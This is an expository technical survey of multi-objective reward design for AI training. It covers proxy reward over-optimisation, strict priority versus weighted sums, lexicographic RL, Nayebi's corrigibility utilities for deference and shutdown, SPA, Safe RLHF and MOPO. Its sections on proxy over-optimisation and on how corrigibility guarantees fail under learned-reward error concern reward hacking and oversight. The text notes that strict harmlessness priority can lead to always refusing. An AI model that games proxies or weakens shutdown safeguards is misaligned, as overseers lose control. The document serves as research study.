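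Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), for a true value of 16, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement. If the system raises these two equally and lowers the other two equally, true value climbs to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to 14.1 at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), below where it started. The sum of revenue and engagement rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

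The loss is limited here because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and extreme changes in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute and steadily rising costs are typically enough. The result assumes that optimisation continues to the end, which a KL penalty prevents. The penalty also partly protects omitted qualities, since it discourages any large change from the reference policy, whether or not a reward model measures it.

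Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an incomplete reward can be useful for a while. An attribute's *sensitivity* is the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement have seven times the sensitivity of the other two, so rewarding them is the right choice at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and optimising the same two attributes further lowers the true value. They therefore recommend updating the reward regularly as the system changes. They prove that if the system can also hold the unrewarded attributes fixed between updates, repeatedly rewarding the most and the least sensitive attributes leads to the best possible state.

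## Can a strict order of priority work with learned rewards?

A developer can put harmlessness first by ranking a harmlessness reward model strictly above a helpfulness one. The helpfulness model then only breaks ties. But learned scores are real numbers with many decimal places, so exact ties almost never occur, and the helpfulness model may have no influence.

Suppose harmlessness takes priority over helpfulness, and responses P and Q have true (harmlessness, helpfulness) scores of (5, 0) and (5, 9). If the learned harmlessness scores are off by at most 0.01, P may get 5.004 and Q 4.997. Strict order then picks P, giving up 9 points of helpfulness for a difference in harmlessness that doesn't exist. If the errors are random and equally likely in either direction, it picks P half the time, and the helpfulness scores have no effect on the choice. A weighted sum is much less sensitive to small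 errors. If each response's estimated sum is off by at most $e$, the chosen response's true sum is at most $2e$ below the best available.

### What slack repairs

Slack treats first scores close to the highest as ties. If every learned first score is within $e$ of the truth, a truly best option's learned score is at most $2e$ below the highest, so slack of $2e$ keeps every truly best option. The winner's true first score is then at most $4e$ below the best. With $e = 0.01$, slack of 0.02 keeps Q as a candidate, and the winner's true harmlessness is at most 0.04 below the best.

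To set the slack, the developer has to know $e$ for every response that training could produce. Accuracy on test data is weak evidence of this, because strong optimisation favours the responses that the reward model overrates. If a dangerous response scores 20 points too high, a slack of 0.02 makes no difference, and a strict order still selects that response, however unhelpful it is.

The developer also has to accept real losses within the slack. Whether a loss of 0.03 on harmlessness is negligible depends on the reward model's scale, which is arbitrary.

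### Strict order in reinforcement learning

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. With several objectives, it needs one estimate for each, and acting well has to include following the order of priority.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published one of the first lexicographic versions of reinforcement learning in 1998. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this version caps each estimate at a threshold, so all actions with estimates above the threshold tie. In 2015, Wray and colleagues instead used slack, the amount a higher-priority objective may fall below its best value to improve a lower-priority one. They proved that their method finds the desired policy if the slack is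 small enough, but Tercan and Prabhu consider the slack allowed by this proof generally too small to express what users want.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general algorithm with a tolerance $\tau$:

1. In the current state, keep the actions whose $Q_1$ is within $\tau$ of the best.
2. Among those, keep the actions whose $Q_2$ is within $\tau$ of the best, and continue down the list.
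3. Choose at random among the remaining actions. Occasionally try any action at all, less and less often as training continues.
4. Observe the rewards $r_i$ and the next state $s'$, and update every estimate:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[r_i + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Bigr].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $A_i(s')$ is the set of actions that remain available in the next state after the higher-priority objectives are applied. This restriction prevents the second estimate from being based on future actions that the first objective rules out.

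Skalse and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under standard conditions on learning and a further condition on $\tau$. This tolerance must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions. Read literally, the condition excludes exact ties, where the difference is zero, even though lower objectives matter only when actions tie. The proof works if the condition refers to the smallest non-zero difference. They call the condition "quite strong", since this difference is usually unknown in advance.

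The tolerance also can't shrink faster than the errors in the estimates, or two tied actions will seem to differ and the algorithm will wrongly discard one. It therefore has to stay above the estimation error and below the smallest real difference. In ordinary Q-learning this eventually becomes possible, because more experience reduces the estimation error. With a learned reward, there may be no suitable tolerance however long training lasts, because more experience doesn't reduce the error in the reward itself.

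For any tolerance, Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

The loss can accumulate because the agent may give up $\tau$ at every step. With $\tau = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total loss is at most 2 points. The third objective has no such guarantee, because extra tolerance can allow an action with a slightly better second score and an arbitrarily bad third one.

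The second family of algorithms changes the policy directly. It improves the first objective, then improves the second while a multiplier penalises any fall in the first, and so on. This happens in a single run, with faster learning rates for higher priorities. Each update follows a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, with weights that change during training.

They tested both families on three tasks with safety first and performance second, with ten runs per task. In a pole-balancing task where leaving a safe region is penalised, the Q-learning version was among the safe methods and earned about as much reward as algorithms that ignored safety. In a grid with unsafe squares, the same version was the safest of all but earned no reward. The policy-based versions were about as safe there as two constrained algorithms and earned more reward. At a busy road junction, every algorithm crashed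 about as often as an agent acting at random, though all got better at reaching their destination.

Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as a graceful failure, because the algorithms fell back on the second objective when the first was too hard. Someone who ranked avoiding collisions first might prefer no driver to one that pursued the second objective instead. The experiments used programmed penalties, such as one point per collision, so they didn't test how errors in a learned reward affect the algorithms.

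### Agents that never arrive

Larger tolerances can cause failures even when the rewards are exact. Suppose an agent's first objective is to reach a goal worth 10 points, and its second is to avoid a penalised tile. The short route to the goal takes two moves and crosses the tile, while a detour around it takes four. With a discount factor of 0.9, on the first objective the short route is worth 9, the detour is worth 7.29, and waiting one move before taking the short route is worth 8.1.

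With a threshold of 10, only the final move onto the goal reaches the threshold. Everywhere else the agent maximises the first objective alone, so it crosses the tile. With a slack of 2, both taking the detour and staying put are acceptable. Both avoid the penalty, so they score the same on the second objective. The agent faces the same choice after every wait and may never set off. This is consistent with the bound of Skalse and colleagues, which allows a loss of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points, more than the goal is worth.

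Tercan and Prabhu found this problem in small mazes. They show that uniform thresholds or slack can't guarantee that the agent reaches the goal when the first objective rewards only reaching it and the second gives no reason to finish. Vamplew and colleagues had earlier found that the algorithm can also fail when the first objective gives rewards along the way, because it doesn't account for the rewards the agent has already received.

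Tercan and Prabhu's remedy replaces Q-learning with a gradient method. At each step, the method finds the most important objective that is still below its threshold and calculates its gradient. It then turns this gradient until it makes an angle of at most $90° - \Delta$ with the gradient of every more important objective. If the gradient of the first objective is (1, 0) and that of the second is (−1, 1), then $\Delta = 0$ gives the direction (0, 1), which neither raises nor lowers the first objective for a very small step. A larger step can still lower the first objective if that objective is curved. Setting $\Delta = 10°$ changes the direction to about (0.17, 0.98), which leaves a small safety margin. If no direction satisfies all the angle limits, the method stops.

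For smooth, concave objectives and small enough steps, they prove that this improves the current objective without lowering any more important one. In practice the method was unreliable. On a maze where the first objective was to avoid penalties along the way, 7 of 10 runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. On a maze of the kind where thresholded Q-learning never reaches the goal, 4 of 10 runs found one.

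Another approach is to solve a series of constrained problems, adding one threshold at a time in order of priority until the problem becomes infeasible. If all the thresholds can be met together, their order doesn't affect the result.

### Large weights in place of strict order

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses a weighted sum of five utilities to build an AI assistant that accepts correction and shutdown. The assistant can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The utilities measure its behaviour, and Nayebi calls their combination lexicographic because the weights are far enough apart. The weights in the table satisfy the conditions for one choice of ranges.

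| Utility | Highest when the assistant | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | waits for approval | −1 or 1 | 34 |
| Switch access | keeps the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | makes only true statements | −1 or 1 | 22 |
| Low impact | leaves other options open | −1 to 0 | 21 |
| Task | does its job well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The construction works because every utility has a limited range. When the assistant waits instead of acting on its own, deference rises from −1 to 1, which adds $2\alpha_1$ to the sum. In the worst case, truthfulness falls by 2, low impact by 1 and the task utility by $2B$, where $B$ is its largest absolute value. Waiting is therefore always better if

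$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5.$$

Switch access doesn't appear because waiting never disables the switch. Similar arguments give $2\alpha_3 > \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$ for truthfulness and $c\,\alpha_4 > 2B\alpha_5$ for low impact, where $c$ is the smallest non-zero impact penalty. The weights must also decrease down the list. With $B = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and a task weight of 1, low impact needs a weight above 20. If the middle three weights are 23, 22 and 21, in list order, deference needs a weight above 33.5.

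These conditions rely on rewards that change in steps of some minimum size. Deference is either −1 or 1, and impact penalties can't be arbitrarily small. But Nayebi suggests measuring deference in language models by the log-probability of a stop token, and impact by distances between the model's internal states. Both measures vary continuously. If the smallest impact penalty were 0.001 instead of 0.1, its weight would have to exceed 2,000. If penalties could be arbitrarily small, no finite weight would be enough.

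For learned utilities, Nayebi bounds the probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \Bigl(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\Bigr)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the left side of one of the three inequalities minus the right side, which gives 1, 21 and 0.1 here. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the policy falls short of the best possible weighted sum, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned sum.

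The weights multiply the errors in the top utilities, so an error of 0.06 in deference changes the sum by 2.04, more than the entire range of the task utility. If each learned utility is off by at most $e$, the sum can be off by $101e$, and the upper limit on the failure probability is about $4{,}460e$ even with perfect optimisation. Making the top four weights ten times larger widens the margins and lowers this limit to about $371e$. Further increases in the same proportions never bring it below about $341e$, because the errors grow as fast as the margins. To guarantee a failure rate below 1%, each utility would have to be accurate to about 0.00003. Actual failures may be much rarer than this worst case, but the guarantee is of little use for reward models of ordinary accuracy.

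The theorem also requires the error limit to hold in every possible situation. Nayebi's abstract mentions mean-squared error instead, which can be small even if a rare situation has a huge error.

Over many steps, a safe choice now might lower every later reward, so the margins must also outweigh this possible loss. In the example, no choice of weights achieves this unless the discount factor $\gamma$ is below about 0.05, so low that the assistant hardly looks beyond the current step. For higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards. But clipping every step's reward to the same range $[-M, M]$ can't meet the condition once $\gamma$ reaches 0.5. The gain from a safe choice is at most $2M$, while the bound allows for a later loss of $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is at least $2M$ when $\gamma \geq 0.5$.

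### Priority alignment in language models

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applies a strict order of priority to training data. A language model writes several responses to each prompt and scores them from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and helpfulness. It then writes an improved response based on all of them and scores that too. The method keeps a prompt only if the improved response beats every earlier one on both scores, and drops prompts whose scores vary too much or not at all. It then pairs the responses to each remaining prompt, preferring the more harmless one and using helpfulness to break ties. The model then trains on these pairs to make the preferred responses more likely.

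The scores are whole numbers, so ties in harmlessness are common and helpfulness influences the ranking. Rounding works like slack with fixed boundaries. Responses worth 8.6 and 9.4 would both score 9, but responses worth 8.49 and 8.51 would score 8 and 9, so a tiny error near a boundary can still decide which response ranks higher. Whole-number scores also make strict order equivalent to a weighted sum. Helpfulness scores differ by at most 9, so if helpfulness has a weight of 1, any weight above 9 on harmlessness gives the same ranking as strict order.

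The strict order affects fewer training pairs than the design suggests. The improved response beats all others on both scores, so it would win its pairs under any positive weights. Training also weights each pair by the difference in the responses' total scores. A response at (9, 3) ranks above one at (7, 5) because it is more harmless, but both total 12, so the pair gets zero weight.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. Huang and colleagues call the weighted baseline Reward Soups, but their version trains on pairs ranked by a weighted sum of the model's own scores.

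| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Weighted scores, 6:4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weighted scores, 7:3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Weighted scores, 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
| Weighted scores, 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Self-Criticism | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| SPA with a standard preference loss | 9.96 | 5.80 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA is at least as good as all four weighted versions on both objectives. This doesn't show that strict order is the reason, because the description of the weighted baseline mentions neither improved responses nor filtering. Chance also seems to have had a large effect on the baseline, since raising the share of harmlessness from 70% to 80% lowered harmlessness by 0.5.

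Strict order wouldn't select SPA from this table. The version with a standard preference loss would win because it is 0.06 points more harmless, despite being 1.34 points less helpful. Huang and colleagues prefer the full method for its overall balance, as most people probably would, but that is a trade-off between the objectives. SPA beats Self-Criticism, which has the model critique and revise its own answers, only if harmlessness counts more than about twice as much as helpfulness.

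### Limits on harm, and a test before release

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a limit on harm instead of a strict priority. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximises average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero. Extra terms in the cost model's training push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, so that zero marks the boundary between them. The method enforces the limit by adjusting a multiplier on the cost during training. Agnihotri (2025) warns in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that multiplier methods often satisfy their constraints poorly or oscillate.

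Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to Safe RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest under a stricter limit, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. They then measure the trained model's costs on $m$ held-out prompts and calculate

$$U = \text{average cost} + t\,\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{m}},$$

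where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the acceptable failure rate. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". For example, suppose the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5, the limit is zero and the acceptable failure rate is 10%. With 4,000 held-out prompts, $U$ is about −0.1 and the model passes. With 100 prompts, $U$ is about 0.44 and it fails.

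In 30 trials with an acceptable failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 straight successes would be only 4%. But every model passed the test, so the trials show that the stricter training limit worked and provide little evidence of how well the test catches bad models. In a separate comparison with one run per limit, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five.

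The new models were also more helpful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged their answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged them less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. A tighter limit on harm shouldn't by itself increase helpfulness, so the gain on both objectives suggests that the Safe RLHF model was not well trained.

The guarantee covers the average output of the learned cost model on prompts like those in the test. If 10% of responses have a cost of 8 and the rest −2, the average is −1 and the language model can pass. Chittepu and colleagues also leave out Safe RLHF's extra terms and train the cost model only on comparisons. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies, so an average cost below zero doesn't necessarily mean that responses are harmless.

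### Minimum win rates

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero by measuring preferences directly. Its method, MOPO, maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's responses to a comparison policy's on the main objective, with a KL penalty. On every other objective, this probability must be at least a chosen level. A level of 0.5 on harmlessness means that people should prefer the policy's responses at least half the time, which is easier to interpret than a minimum reward of 3.7.

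MOPO uses a pessimistic estimate of each constrained objective, because an error there can make a policy seem to meet a required level when it doesn't. It gets this estimate by giving more weight to the responses in the dataset that do badly on that objective, up to a limit on how much the weights may change. It treats errors in the main objective differently, because they do little harm if they leave the ranking of responses intact.

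Suppose four equally weighted responses have estimated win rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 on harmlessness. Their average is 0.55, above a required level of 0.5. If the weights may move by a KL divergence of about 0.21, the pessimistic average is 0.45, so the policy fails the requirement and the method puts more weight on harmlessness. This protects against chance errors in a limited dataset, but it can't reveal a kind of harmful response that the dataset doesn't contain, since it only reweights existing examples.

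On a synthetic problem with a known Pareto front, MOPO came close to the front. Training on either objective alone, on pairs where both objectives agreed, or on a fixed weighted sum missed large parts of it. Agnihotri and colleagues also report that language models with several billion parameters trained with MOPO dominated those trained with competing methods.

### A ranking or a minimum level?

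Skalse and colleagues prefer a strict order of priority to a minimum safety level when nobody knows how safe a policy can be, since the minimum may turn out to be unreachable. If the minimum is easy to reach, a strict order keeps improving safety beyond it. With a minimum of 5 on harmlessness, a constrained method would choose a policy that scores 5 on harmlessness and 7 on helpfulness over one that scores 9 and 6.99, although almost everyone would give up 0.01 of helpfulness for that much extra safety.

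A minimum level is also sensitive to small errors, but only in scores near the minimum. If the minimum is 5, a method that must choose a single response would reject Q, whose learned harmlessness score is 4.997. A randomised policy can make up the shortfall if a clearly safer response is available. Suppose a refusal scores 10 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness. Giving the refusal 0.06% of the time and Q otherwise meets the minimum on average and lowers average helpfulness by only about 0.005, whereas a strict order of priority would always refuse.
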